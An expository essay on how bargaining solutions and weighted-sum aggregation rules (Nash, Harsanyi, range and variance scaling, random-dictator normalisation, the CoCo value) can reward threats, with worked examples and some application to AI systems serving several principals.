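# Combining several agents' utility functions without rewarding threats

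## How threats enter a joint decision

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning what several people want into one choice. Parliaments, trustees, company boards and computer systems that take instructions from more than one person all face it. In the usual formal statement, a joint decision-maker acts for several principals, who may be people or other agents. Each principal has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number according to how much that principal wants it. The decision-maker needs an aggregation rule, which takes the utility functions and returns either one choice or one combined utility function to maximise.

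Many natural rules for combining utility functions give a principal more if it can hurt the others, or would enjoy hurting them, even when nobody ends up hurt. Outsiders can also try to extort the combined decision-maker. Bargaining theory, which studies how people divide the gains from cooperating, shows the first problem clearly because the power to hurt affects the outcome there through a single pair of numbers.

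### Utilities, lotteries and fallbacks

A ranking of outcomes carries too little information to bargain with, because it doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers one outcome to another. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) followed von Neumann and Morgenstern in starting from preferences over lotteries. In his example, Mr Smith may expect a Buick for certain, a Cadillac for certain, or a coin toss between the two. If no car has utility 0 for Smith, a Cadillac has utility 1, and he finds a certain Buick exactly as good as a 70% chance of the Cadillac, then the Buick has utility 0.7. If his preferences over such gambles meet a few modest consistency conditions, one function represents all of them, and the utility of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

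An agent's utility function has no natural zero or unit, because multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the preferences it describes. So we can't yet compare ten units of Alice's utility with ten of Bob's.

*Bargaining Solutions* (Demuynck, 2026) gives the standard definition of a two-person bargaining problem as the set of all pairs of utilities the two people can reach, together with the disagreement point, which is the pair they get if they fail to agree. The set is convex, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members, because two people who could sign either of two agreements could also toss a coin to choose between them. An outcome in the set is Pareto efficient if no other outcome in the set makes one person better off without making the other worse off.

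Most of what follows depends on the disagreement point (also called the baseline, the fallback or, by Demuynck, the "threat point"), but the theory offers no single way of finding it. It might be the result of what the two principals would actually do after talks collapsed. It might instead be each principal's maximin payoff, the most that principal can secure whatever the others do. These can be very different. Alice may do quite well if Bob walks away and leaves her alone, but the most she can secure if he devotes himself to ruining her may be very little.

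### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash's rule picks the agreement at which the product of the two gains is largest, where each gain counts from the disagreement point. In symbols, with utilities u1 and u2 and disagreement payoffs d1 and d2, it maximises (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2) over the agreements that leave neither side below the fallback. (A different tradition, which rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, adds utilities up with weights.)

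Nash derived this seemingly arbitrary product from four conditions that are individually hard to object to. The two should not settle on an agreement if another is better for both. If their situations are symmetric, they should gain equally, which Nash interpreted as equal bargaining skill. If they would choose a certain agreement from a large set, they should still choose it from any smaller set that contains it. Finally, rescaling either one's utility should not change which agreement they choose.

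The proof starts by shifting both utilities so that the fallback is (0, 0), then scaling them so that the available point with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1). No available point can now have utilities that sum to more than 2, because a lottery between (1, 1) and a small chance of such a point would have a product above 1. The available set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the two players and has one edge on the line u1 + u2 = 2. Symmetry and efficiency make (1, 1) the solution for the square. The original set is smaller and contains (1, 1), so (1, 1) is its solution too.

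In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. With the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a larger sum (18 against 17) but a smaller product (56). Bill gives up the ball only because he has no better way of passing something of value to Jack.

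Economists call utility transferable when the principals can pay one another in a currency they all value alike, so that a payment adds to one payoff exactly what it takes from another. *Bargaining* (Chen 2008) uses the example of a partnership worth 4 to one player and 6 to the other, who would each get 2 if they stayed apart. Under Nash's rule, the second player pays the first 1 unit, so both end with 5, a gain of 3 each.

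Equal gains are the general result here. Let S be the largest total the two can produce together. Their gains over the fallback must sum to S − d1 − d2, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. So each gains half of S − d1 − d2, and the first player ends up with

u1 = (S + d1 − d2) / 2,

and the second with the rest. A player's share rises with that player's own fallback and falls with the other's.

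### What a unit of harm earns

When two people can split 100 but get nothing if they fail to agree, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each receives 50. If the second person can lower the first person's fallback to −40 without lowering their own, the rule maximises (u1 + 40)(100 − u1), which gives 30 to the first person and 70 to the second. This split still counts as even under the rule, because each person gains 70 relative to the new disagreement point. The threat of 40 units of harm has moved 20 units of money to the second person, even though no harm was carried out. Under this formula, each unit of threatened harm always moves half a unit of money.

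In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor gives the same exchange rate in dollars. If one side has an option it doesn't care about, but the other side would pay $1000 to avoid it, the option earns its owner $500. Diffractor objects that this encourages everyone, before they negotiate, to invent ever nastier ways of hurting the others, purely for their effect on the negotiation.

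A harmful fallback can help the second person even if carrying it out would hurt them too. Suppose they would lose 10. The fallback is then (−40, −10) and the split is 35 to 65, which still gives them more than 50. Under this rule, a harmful fallback benefits the person who adopts it whenever it would hurt the other side more. Real threats can work even when they would hurt the threatener more. Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a driver may successfully threaten to smash his new car into someone's old one. Nash's formula would reduce this driver's share, because it always splits the difference. Schelling's driver instead makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand and has arranged matters so that he cannot back down.

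When both people can make threats, both can end up worse off. Suppose that building the means to inflict a loss of 40 lowers the builder's own payoff by 5. If only one person builds it, that person nets 65 and the other gets 30. If both build it, their fallbacks fall equally, so the split returns to 50 each, minus the 5 each used to build. Building is better whatever the other person does (65 against 50 if the other stays unarmed, 45 against 30 if not), so two sensible people both build and end up with 45 each instead of 50.

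Nash limited his first paper at the outset to cases where neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so neither has anything to threaten with. Three years later, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role and made the choice of threat part of the game. The difficulty comes from applying the product rule, or any other rule built on a fallback, to cases the first paper excluded.

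An AI system that serves several people is well outside it. Its aggregation rule exists before any particular dispute does, and its users can read the rule or work it out by trial, so they have time to prepare: to acquire the means of harm, to shift the status quo, or to present themselves as more spiteful than they are. It may also decide many things at once, and Schelling observed that an extortionate threat often works only if somebody can attach it to an ordinary negotiation. Delegates with instructions to discuss tariffs on cheese and cars, and nothing else, are hard to pressure with a punitive tariff on some third product. A system that weighs everything its users care about has no such narrow agenda. On the other hand, advance notice also helps the defence. Schelling's advice to a potential victim is to be visibly committed, or visibly deaf, before anyone makes the threat, and a published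 rule that gives threats no weight is a commitment of that sort. (If someone makes the threat anyway, he added, both sides lose.)

### Alice and Bob

One small example is enough to compare quite different rules. Alice can only pay Bob. Bob chooses between his own project, which gives Alice 0 and Bob 40, and a shared project, which gives Alice 60 and Bob 30. Utility is transferable. Bob may also acquire a device that reduces Alice's utility by 100 if he uses it and doesn't reduce his own.

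| What Bob does | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Own project | 0 | 40 |
| Shared project | 60 | 30 |
| Own project, uses the device | −100 | 40 |
| Shared project, uses the device | −40 | 30 |

Without the device, Bob's natural fallback is his own project, so the disagreement point is (0, 40). The shared project yields a total of 90, which is 50 more than the fallback. Nash's rule gives each of them half of the extra 50, so Bob carries out the shared project and Alice pays him 35, which leaves her with 25 and him with 65. Bob's larger share is legitimate because he gives up something he values to help Alice, and she compensates him and shares her gain.

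If the fallback includes the device, it becomes (−100, 40). Alice then pays 85 and finishes at −25, and Bob finishes at 115. She is worse off than if she had never dealt with Bob, but the rule still counts this as a gain of 75 over her fallback. Using maximin payoffs as the baseline does not help, because Alice's maximin payoff drops from 0 to −100 as soon as Bob owns the device.

### Threats, offers, warnings and hostile preferences

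To ignore threats and leave everything else alone, the decision-maker has to know which proposals are threats. Philosophers have argued about what counts as a threat for more than fifty years.

The modern discussion begins with Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes it, one person coerces another by announcing that a certain action will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than refraining; the other person believes this and refrains partly because of it. Under a bargaining rule, a harmful option can affect the outcome without most of these conditions. In the split of 100 above, nobody announced anything. The existence of the harmful option was enough to change the split, because the rule factored in the harm as a frightened victim would otherwise have done.

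A second problem with announcements is that threats and offers can both take the form "I will do this if and only if you do that." The encyclopedia's example is "Your money or your life", which could come from a robber in an alley or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Kiener, in *Coercion*, gives the usual distinction, that a threat proposes to make someone worse off for not complying, while an offer proposes to make someone better off for complying. This distinction again depends on a baseline against which to judge whether someone is worse or better off.

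Nozick suggested judging whether a proposal is a threat or an offer by comparing it with the normal or expected course of events, then gave a case that challenges this baseline. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day he proposes to omit the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but plainly a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick therefore used whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers the moral one.

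Several philosophers have proposed alternatives. Michael Gorr would let the recipient's preferences settle the matter in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people would like all sorts of things, including free electricity, so a power company that cuts off customers who do not pay appears to be coercing them. Alan Wertheimer asked whether the proposal would leave the recipient worse off than he or she ought to be, which often depends on whether it would violate a right. For a proposal to coerce, and not merely threaten, he also required that the victim have no reasonable choice but to give in. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue. A course handout, *Coercion* (2026), presents Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices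 makes his customers worse off than they normally were, yet has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline" instead.

The encyclopedia's survey treats moralised accounts like Wertheimer's as somewhat more plausible than non-moralised ones. In support of non-moralised accounts, Kiener acknowledges that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce, even when the threat is legitimate. Moralised accounts also have a practical drawback for an aggregation rule. They require a prior theory of who has a right to what, and the principals may have needed a rule because they disagree about that.

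Schelling's approach relies less on morality than on psychology. Someone who says he will fight if attacked, or cut his price if a competitor does, is only reporting his own incentives. This is naturally called a warning, and if it deters, both parties benefit. A threat differs because it announces an act that the speaker would have no incentive to perform, before the event or after, and that serves only to deter. A workable definition of a threat is therefore a commitment to do something harmful that the threatener would not do if it could not change the victim's behaviour.

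Under this definition, most of what Bob might say is an offer, a warning or a threat. "Pay me 20 and I will do the shared project" is an offer, since it would leave Alice with 40 where she would otherwise have 0. "If you don't pay, I will do my own project" is an honest warning, because he would get 40 from it rather than 30. "Pay me or I will use the device" is a threat, since using the device does nothing for Bob. Diffractor draws much the same distinction when calling some disagreement points suspect. If talks broke down, Bob would still want to carry out a plan to do his own project, but he would regret a plan to use the device only because Alice hates it.

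Bob may instead have a hostile preference, meaning that he wants Alice to be harmed for its own sake. He would then use the device even if she could not respond, so telling her that he will use it is a warning, and asking for something in return for holding back is, on Schelling's test, an offer. By the same test, Nozick's slave owner is making an offer, because he was going to beat the slave anyway. A rule that filtered out every threat in the strict sense would therefore still reward both men for stopping, and hardly anyone will be happy with that. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell such offers from threats, since, as Schelling noted, one way to make a threat credible is to pretend to want revenge enough to outweigh the damage to oneself.

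An aggregation rule cannot be neutral about baselines, because its disagreement point is itself a choice of baseline. Suppose Bob has been running the device every day for years. If the disagreement point is based on recent history, Alice's baseline utility is −100, and Bob is rewarded for having started early. Setting her baseline at 0 instead presupposes that Bob should not have been running the device, and that judgment needs a justification.

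### Five tests for a rule

Since no definition of a threat settles every case, it is safer to examine a rule against several kinds of pressure separately.

1. Unconditional harm options. Bob gains an option to lower Alice's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever she does. The device is one. ("Unconditional" describes the harm and not Bob's use of it; he can still tie it to a demand.) A rule passes if the option leaves the outcome where it was, so that a rule which gave Alice 25 and Bob 65 before the device arrived still does so afterwards.

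2. Conditional harm options. Here the harm reaches Alice only if she fails to comply. Imagine that Bob installs a mechanism that costs her 100 if she withholds a payment and nothing if she makes it, and that he then has no further say. Schelling described this manoeuvre as leaving the other party the last clear chance to avoid disaster. It is harder to neutralise than a fixed loss, because the damage now depends on Alice's own choice and there is no constant amount for the rule to cancel.

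3. Hostile preferences. Bob has no device, but he wants Alice to do badly. Go back to the split of 100 from a fallback of (0, 0), and let Bob's utility be his own money minus Alice's. At 50 each his utility is 0, no better than the fallback, so Nash's rule counts him as having gained nothing and compensates him. It maximises u1 × (100 − 2u1), where u1 is Alice's money, and gives her 25 and Bob 75. His malice has earned him 25 without a threat from anybody.

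4. Misstated preferences. A perfectly selfish Bob could claim to be that spiteful Bob and collect the same 75. Nash assumed that each bargainer has full knowledge of the other's tastes, which rules this out by fiat. A decision-maker that has to ask its principals what they want can assume nothing of the kind.

5. Threats by outsiders. Carol is not a principal, but she can damage something the principals care about, and she addresses her demand to the decision-maker that acts for them. A rule can be fair between Alice and Bob and still produce a combined agent that gives in to Carol every time. Schelling's remedies here are mostly ways of being out of reach (a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home); a more recent proposal gives the agent a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal meant to draw threats away from what its principals value.

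A rule that always picks the same outcome passes all five tests, because nothing that anyone builds, wants, claims or threatens can change its choice. But such a rule is useless because it ignores what the principals want. The tests are hard to pass only for a rule that must also respond to the principals' real interests and reach Pareto-efficient outcomes.

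## Adding up utilities with weights

The simplest rule that responds to everyone's interests multiplies each principal's utility by a positive weight, adds the results and picks the option with the largest total. Its choices are Pareto efficient, because any option that was better for one principal and worse for nobody would have a larger total. According to a well-known argument, a rational decision-maker who respects unanimous preferences must use this kind of rule.

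### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's argument, published in 1955, has two premises. The first is that each principal, and the decision-maker too, ranks lotteries as von Neumann and Morgenstern described. The second is a Pareto condition for lotteries: if every principal finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the decision-maker. If at least one principal also finds it strictly better, the decision-maker does too. It follows that the decision-maker's utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions.

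*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a version of the proof that needs little mathematics. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a utility scale from 0 (a coconut) to 1 (a banana). The decision-maker's scale runs from 0 (both get coconuts) to 1 (both get bananas). Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. We want to find x, the decision-maker's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

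In one coin toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In a second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the tosses, so by the Pareto condition the decision-maker is too. If the decision-maker assigns 0 to both getting coconuts and x to Ann getting an apple and Bob a strawberry, the first toss is worth x/2. The second is worth half the sum of its two outcomes' values, so x must equal the value of only Ann getting her apple plus the value of only Bob getting his strawberry.

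An apple is as good for Ann as a lottery that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. If we treat only Ann, Bob gets a coconut in any case, so we can swap her apple for the lottery. Treating only Ann is therefore worth a × w, where w is the decision-maker's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. In the same way, treating only Bob is worth s × v, where v is the utility for giving Bob a banana and Ann a coconut. So x = aw + sv, which is a weighted sum.

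Critics of the theorem often object to the coin tosses. The proof assumes that the decision-maker doesn't care whether Ann's luck and Bob's luck coincide, but people who care about fairness often do. In the discussion under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on aggregating everyone's preferences in one AI system, a commenter imagined two agents. One wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants 90% of it turned into staples. If they fought, each would have a 30% chance of winning. Both would prefer an even coin toss to the fight, but a system that maximises a weighted sum never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its possible outcomes, so it can do just as well by giving everything to one agent. One remedy raised in the discussion is to toss the coin once, before the system starts, to decide which utility function it will have.

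The premises also don't determine w and v, which matters more for resisting threats. In the fruit example, the weights must add up to 1 because a banana for each is worth 1, but w could be 0.5 or 0.99. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) starts from the observation that Harsanyi proved that weights exist but left it to others to find them.

### Weights fixed in advance

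Bob's device earned him money under Nash's rule by lowering Alice's fallback, but a weighted sum doesn't use a fallback. Suppose the decision-maker chose its weights before Bob had the device, and the weights are equal in the currency that Alice and Bob share. Bob's own project then has a total of 40, and the shared project has a total of 90. Using the device subtracts 100 from either total, leaving −60 or −10. The decision-maker will never pick these options, and because the weights don't depend on which options exist, adding them doesn't change how the other two compare. The same reasoning applies to every unconditional harm option.

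When the set of available agreements is convex, the agreement that Nash's rule picks also maximises a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, in which each principal's weight is 1 divided by that principal's gain over the fallback. Threats can therefore change the outcome because the weights depend on the fallbacks. Fixing the weights beforehand removes this dependence.

Unfortunately, a weighted sum ignores legitimate fallbacks too. Bob gives up 10 when he does the shared project, and under Nash's rule Alice pays him 35. With equal weights, a payment from Alice to Bob doesn't change the total, so the sum doesn't determine whether she should pay him. If her weight is even slightly larger than his, she pays nothing and he ends up with 30, which is 10 less than he could have had on his own. If his weight is slightly larger, she pays as much as she can. Principals who expect to do worse than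 they would on their own have a reason to stay out of the arrangement or wreck it. The commenter who imagined the paperclips and staples made this point about people with the power to shut down an AI project.

Fixed weights don't protect against conditional harm either, once it is in place. Suppose Bob installs a mechanism that will lower Alice's utility by 100 unless she transfers 30 units of utility to him. With equal weights, the transfer leaves the total unchanged, while refusing lowers it by 100, so the decision-maker has Alice make the transfer. Bob gets the outcome he arranged, and no weights fixed earlier could have shown the decision-maker that he set up the harm only to extract the transfer.

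An agent with hostile preferences gains even more under a sum with fixed weights than under Nash's rule. In the split of 100 where Bob's utility is his own money minus Alice's, Nash's rule gave him 75. If we add the two utilities with equal weights, Alice's money cancels out and the total is Bob's money, so he gets all 100. The weight on Alice's utility would have to be more than twice the weight on Bob's to prevent this.

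"Equal weights" means nothing until someone defines a unit of utility for each principal. If the units come from the principals' own accounts of how strongly they feel, whoever feels most strongly (or claims to) decides everything. Philosophers call such a person a utility monster. One answer in the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) was to multiply the monster's utility by a small coefficient. That may work for a monster who exists when someone sets the weights, but it does nothing about later ones. In the same comments, one reader compared the incentive to become a utility monster with the incentive to stuff ballot boxes, and another suggested brainwashing a group of people into holding the values one likes and then turning them into utility monsters. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, so it does not cover these cases.

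We could try to set the units using a common standard. A commenter on researcher Stuart Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested scaling utilities so that one dollar is worth the same to everyone. But somebody who hardly cares about dollars would then get an enormous weight on everything else. Most proposals instead compute the unit from each agent's utility function.

### Scaling by range and by variance

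To scale by range, we give each principal's worst option the value 0 and the best option the value 1, place the other options proportionally in between, and then add up each option's values across principals. A principal no longer gains by multiplying its utilities by a million, because the scaling divides by the same million. Peitler and Schlag derive this rule from axioms. The decision-maker must be rational in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense, respect the Pareto condition and treat principals anonymously. The axioms also limit how far the ranking of the options may depend on anything else.

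The fullest study of such methods is Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020). They mainly consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the mathematics is the same for a decision-maker with several principals. They judge a method by whether it gives every theory "equal say", and they think range scaling fails badly. In their example, Sophie gives 1% credence to an absolute ban on lying and 99% to a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She could save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. On the absolutist theory, almost every option is either permissible or forbidden, so a lie sits at the bottom of its range, and range scaling makes it as bad as ten billion lives of agony. Range scaling therefore forbids Sophie to lie, even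 if her credence in the ban is only 0.000001%.

They prefer to rescale each function so that its variance, the average squared distance of the options' utilities from their mean, is 1. Their argument treats a utility function over n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A function that is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the choice, so they measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest indifferent function. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so functions with equal variance have equal influence. The result depends on using Euclidean distance. Another standard measure of distance leads back to the range, which is one reason they recommend variance only tentatively.

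Both methods stop agents from gaining influence by multiplying their utilities by a large number, but they make the weights depend on the options again, so a threat can change the weights. Suppose Alice and Bob have four options, with no side payments. P is worth 10 to Alice and 4 to Bob, written (10, 4). Q is (0, 10), R is (5, 0) and K is (7, 8). P is Alice's favourite, Q is Bob's, and K is a good compromise. Bob then gains the ability to bring about H, which is (−90, 0). Nobody would choose H, since P and K are better for everyone.

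| Option | Alice, Bob | Range-scaled total without H | Range-scaled total with H |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 4 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Q | 0, 10 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| R | 5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| K | 7, 8 | 1.50 | 1.77 |
| H | −90, 0 | – | 0.00 |

Without H, both ranges run from 0 to 10 and K has the highest sum. With H, Alice's range runs from −90 to 10, which is ten times as long, while Bob's stays the same. After rescaling, all of Alice's realistic options fall between 0.90 and 1.00, so the difference between her best and worst realistic outcomes counts for a tenth of what it did. Q now has the highest sum, and Alice's utility falls from 7 to 0 even though Bob hasn't carried out, or even mentioned, any harm.

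H could be much less bad for Alice and still make Q win, as long as it is worth less than −25 to her. R already has the same effect on Bob on a small scale. Nobody would choose R either, since K is better for both, but it widens Bob's range from 6 to 10. If Alice prepares an outcome worth −90 to Bob and 0 to her, the two ranges are equal again and K again has the highest weighted sum, so this rule gives agents the same incentive for an arms race as Nash's.

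Armstrong worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he wrote that it isn't clear why the worst possible outcome should matter, and that counting it seems to make a utility function vulnerable to extortion. He still found that range scaling had the best formal properties of the methods he compared.

Variance scaling does no better on this example. If the options are weighted equally, it picks K when H is excluded and Q when H is included. It picks K even with H included if H has less than about 2% of the total weight. But Armstrong noted that adding duplicates of an option changes the variance. Bob could therefore get around such a limit by finding many slightly different ways to cause the same disaster, unless the weights were set to account for this.

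Peitler and Schlag's axioms show why H has this power under range scaling. In their version for a given list of options, we may delete an option without affecting the rest only if every principal is indifferent between it and some lottery over the options that remain. K meets this condition, but H doesn't, because no lottery over P, Q, R and K gives Alice a utility as low as H's −90. Under the axioms, H therefore counts as relevant information about how much Alice has to lose. That would be right if H had come from nature, but it came from Bob.

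An obvious reply is to set the scale once, across all the decisions that might ever come up. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour this on other grounds. They prove that scaling separately for each decision leads to cycles. With range scaling, for example, when there are only two options, everyone's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0. The sum is then a majority vote, and majorities of three voters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the scale instead depends on the options that the decision-maker expected to face before it knew anything about the case, Bob doesn't change it by building one new device. This amounts to fixing the weights in advance, and has the same advantages and drawbacks. It is also hard to apply, as they admit, because one would need to know roughly where an option ranks among all possible options. Peitler and Schlag have a second version of range scaling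 that counts every possible outcome, available or not. Bob then gains nothing by building the device, but only because Alice's weight was already low due to the terrible things that could conceivably happen to her.

### Scaling by what a random dictator puts at stake

H causes the problem because it sets the scale even though nobody wants it. Armstrong at first favoured measuring each utility function from the average option to the best one. This method doesn't use the worst option as an endpoint, but a disaster still lowers the average, and in the example the method also switches from K to Q. It would be better to measure from a point that H doesn't affect.

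A comment on Armstrong's LessWrong post *Combining individual preference utility functions* proposes a way to do this. It imagines a lottery in which one principal, the "random dictator", is drawn by lot and decides everything. Each principal's unit of utility is the amount that principal would expect to lose in this lottery, compared with having his or her own way. Other proposals use the same lottery as a disagreement point from which delegates negotiate, but here it only sets the units. Armstrong (2019), in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, describes essentially the same scale and gives as one reason for it that the random dictator never chooses an option that everybody objects to.

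The calculation for Alice and Bob goes as follows.

1. Shift each utility function so that its holder's favourite option has the value 0. Every other option then has a negative value, which is what the holder loses by not getting the favourite. For Alice, K becomes −3 and Q becomes −10. For Bob, K becomes −2 and P becomes −6.
2. Work out what each principal would get on average from the random dictator, who picks P or Q with equal probability. Alice would get (0 − 10)/2 = −5 and Bob would get (−6 + 0)/2 = −3.
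3. Divide Alice's values by 5 and Bob's by 3, so that the lottery is worth −1 to each of them.
4. Add, and pick the option with the highest total.

| Option | Alice, scaled | Bob, scaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Q | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| R | −1 | −3.33 | −4.33 |
| K | −0.60 | −0.67 | −1.27 |
| H | −20 | −3.33 | −23.33 |

K wins by the same margin whether or not H is available, because no dictator would pick H, so H never enters step 2. The same argument applies to any option that is worse for everyone than some other option. The rule also works without transferable utility.

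P and Q tie at −2, and with two principals the two favourites always tie. Alice's unit is half of what she loses when Bob gets his way, so under Bob's favourite she loses exactly 2 units and he loses nothing. The reverse holds for her favourite. *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (Segal, 2000) presented a related axiomatic approach much earlier, in which each person's weight is the inverse of the most utility that person could get from society's resources.

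Because the two favourites tie, the choice depends on the compromises available. Under K, Alice loses 3 of the 10 points between her favourite and Bob's, or 30%, and Bob loses 2 of his 6 points, or 33%. A compromise beats both favourites whenever these two percentages add up to less than 100. If no option meets this condition, the rule gives no reason to prefer either favourite, and a coin toss is as good a way to choose as any.

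This is less attractive when one of the two barely minds which favourite is chosen. Suppose Q is replaced by an option worth (9.9, 10). Alice now loses only 0.1 by moving from P to Q, a fiftieth of what she loses by moving from P to R, and Bob still gains 6, yet the two favourites still tie. K, meanwhile, costs Alice thirty times the gap between the favourites, so her near-indifference has given her something like a veto over it. If she became completely indifferent between P and Q, she would have nothing at stake and step 3 would divide by zero. In that case the comment uses her utility for a "null universe" as the unit, while Armstrong would use everyone else's preferences to help choose from among her favourites. Either way, Q then beats P outright instead of tying with it.

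With more principals, Armstrong worried that the method counts majorities twice. Suppose nine principals want one thing, a tenth wants another, and each would lose 1 by not getting it. Under the random dictator, each of the nine has a one-in-ten chance of losing, so their unit is 0.1, while the tenth has a nine-in-ten chance and a unit of 0.9. Overruling the nine therefore means a total loss of 90 scaled units, and overruling the tenth means a loss of about 1.1. The ratio is 81 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 in a plain sum. In general, two such groups have influence in proportion to the squares of their sizes.

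The protection against threats is also weaker than the example suggests. Suppose Bob has a device he could use alongside his favourite, Q, which adds an option worth (−90, 10). He is indifferent between using it and not. Under the comment's rule for computing Alice's unit, an indifferent dictator does what is best for Alice, so the device doesn't affect her unit and K still wins. But if Bob gets the slightest pleasure from using the device, so that the option is worth (−90, 10.01), it becomes his only favourite. Alice's unit then rises from 5 to 50, her losses count for a tenth as much, and Q has the highest sum. A change of 0.01 in Bob's utility has lowered Alice's by 7. Bob could get the same result by merely claiming to enjoy using the device.

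The comment mentions "multiple discontinuities" of this kind. It also lists "threat resistance" among the rule's properties, but doesn't define it and gives no proofs. The claim of threat resistance holds for harm that nobody wants for its own sake, since no randomly chosen dictator would do it, but fails when someone with hostile preferences would do the harm if given complete power.

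## Bargaining in which the power to hurt sets the shares

Unlike a weighted sum, a bargaining rule never leaves Bob worse off than his fallback, but someone has to specify that fallback. Nash took it as given in his first paper on bargaining and had the players choose it in his second.

### Choosing the fallback

Game theorists call threats fixed if the situation determines what happens without an agreement, and variable if each player can choose among several ways to retaliate and commit to one. Nash's 1953 game has variable threats. Each player first commits to an action to carry out if there is no agreement, and the two actions together determine the disagreement point. The players then divide the gains by the product rule, counting from that point. Since both know how the gains will be divided, each picks a threat for its effect on the final split, however bad the threat would be to carry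 out. In an early version of the work, Nash described two ways to derive the solution, one from axioms and the other from a model of the negotiation as a game.

If the players can pay one another, the first player's share is again (S + d1 − d2)/2. No threat changes S, the largest total, so the first player wants d1 − d2 to be as large as possible and the second wants it to be as small as possible. This makes choosing threats a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann showed in 1928 that such a game has a minimax value, an average payoff that one side can guarantee itself and the other can stop it from exceeding. The final split is therefore the same even if a player has several equally good threats.

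### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call this split the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. For the first player it is

½ × (largest possible u1 + u2) + ½ × (minimax value of u1 − u2),

and the second player gets the rest of the total.

The two halves correspond to two games that together make up the original one. Each player's payoff equals the average of the two players' payoffs, plus or minus half the difference between them. In the first game both players receive the average, so their interests are identical and they should pick the outcome with the highest average. In the second they receive only the plus or minus half-difference, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The CoCo value adds the solutions of these two games.

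In their example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where customers buy 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they buy 100. If both sellers go to the same place, they split its customers equally. The first seller makes $1 per hot dog and the second makes $2.

| | Second seller at airport | Second seller at beach |
|---|---|---|
| First seller at airport | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| First seller at beach | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

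The two sellers earn the most together, 240, when the second is alone at the beach. If each instead tries to out-earn the other by as much as possible, both go to the beach and the first finishes 50 behind. The first seller's CoCo value is half the total minus half that gap, or 120 − 25 = 95, and the second's is 145. To reach these values, the first seller goes to the airport, earns 40, and receives 55 from the second.

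Diffractor finds this result acceptable, which makes sense because the best threat in this game is ordinary competition. Each seller earns more at the beach wherever the other goes, so both would go there even if they never spoke.

The value also applies when players have different information. In a second version of the example, the beach has 200 customers on sunny days and none on cloudy days. Sunny and cloudy days are equally likely, and only the first seller knows the forecast. Average demand is unchanged, but the sellers can earn 260 on average instead of 240 if they share the forecast. The first seller's value rises from 95 to 115 and the second's stays at 145, so the first seller receives the entire gain of 20 from sharing the forecast.

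### The case for it

Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only rule for two players with transferable utility that meets six conditions:

1. The two values add up to the largest expected total that the players could reach by sharing what they know.
2. Adding a constant to one player's payoff in every outcome adds the same constant to that player's value and leaves the other's alone.
3. Taking an action away from a player can't raise that player's value.
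4. A player who would get strictly more than the other under every joint plan has a value at least as large as the other's.
5. Removing an action makes no difference if its owner can produce the same results by choosing at random among the remaining ones.
6. Giving a player less information can't raise that player's value.

None of these mentions threats, and each sounds reasonable on its own. The value also has respected precedents. Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten each proposed a solution for games in which players can threaten one another, and Kalai and Kalai point out that these solutions all coincide when there are side payments and full information.

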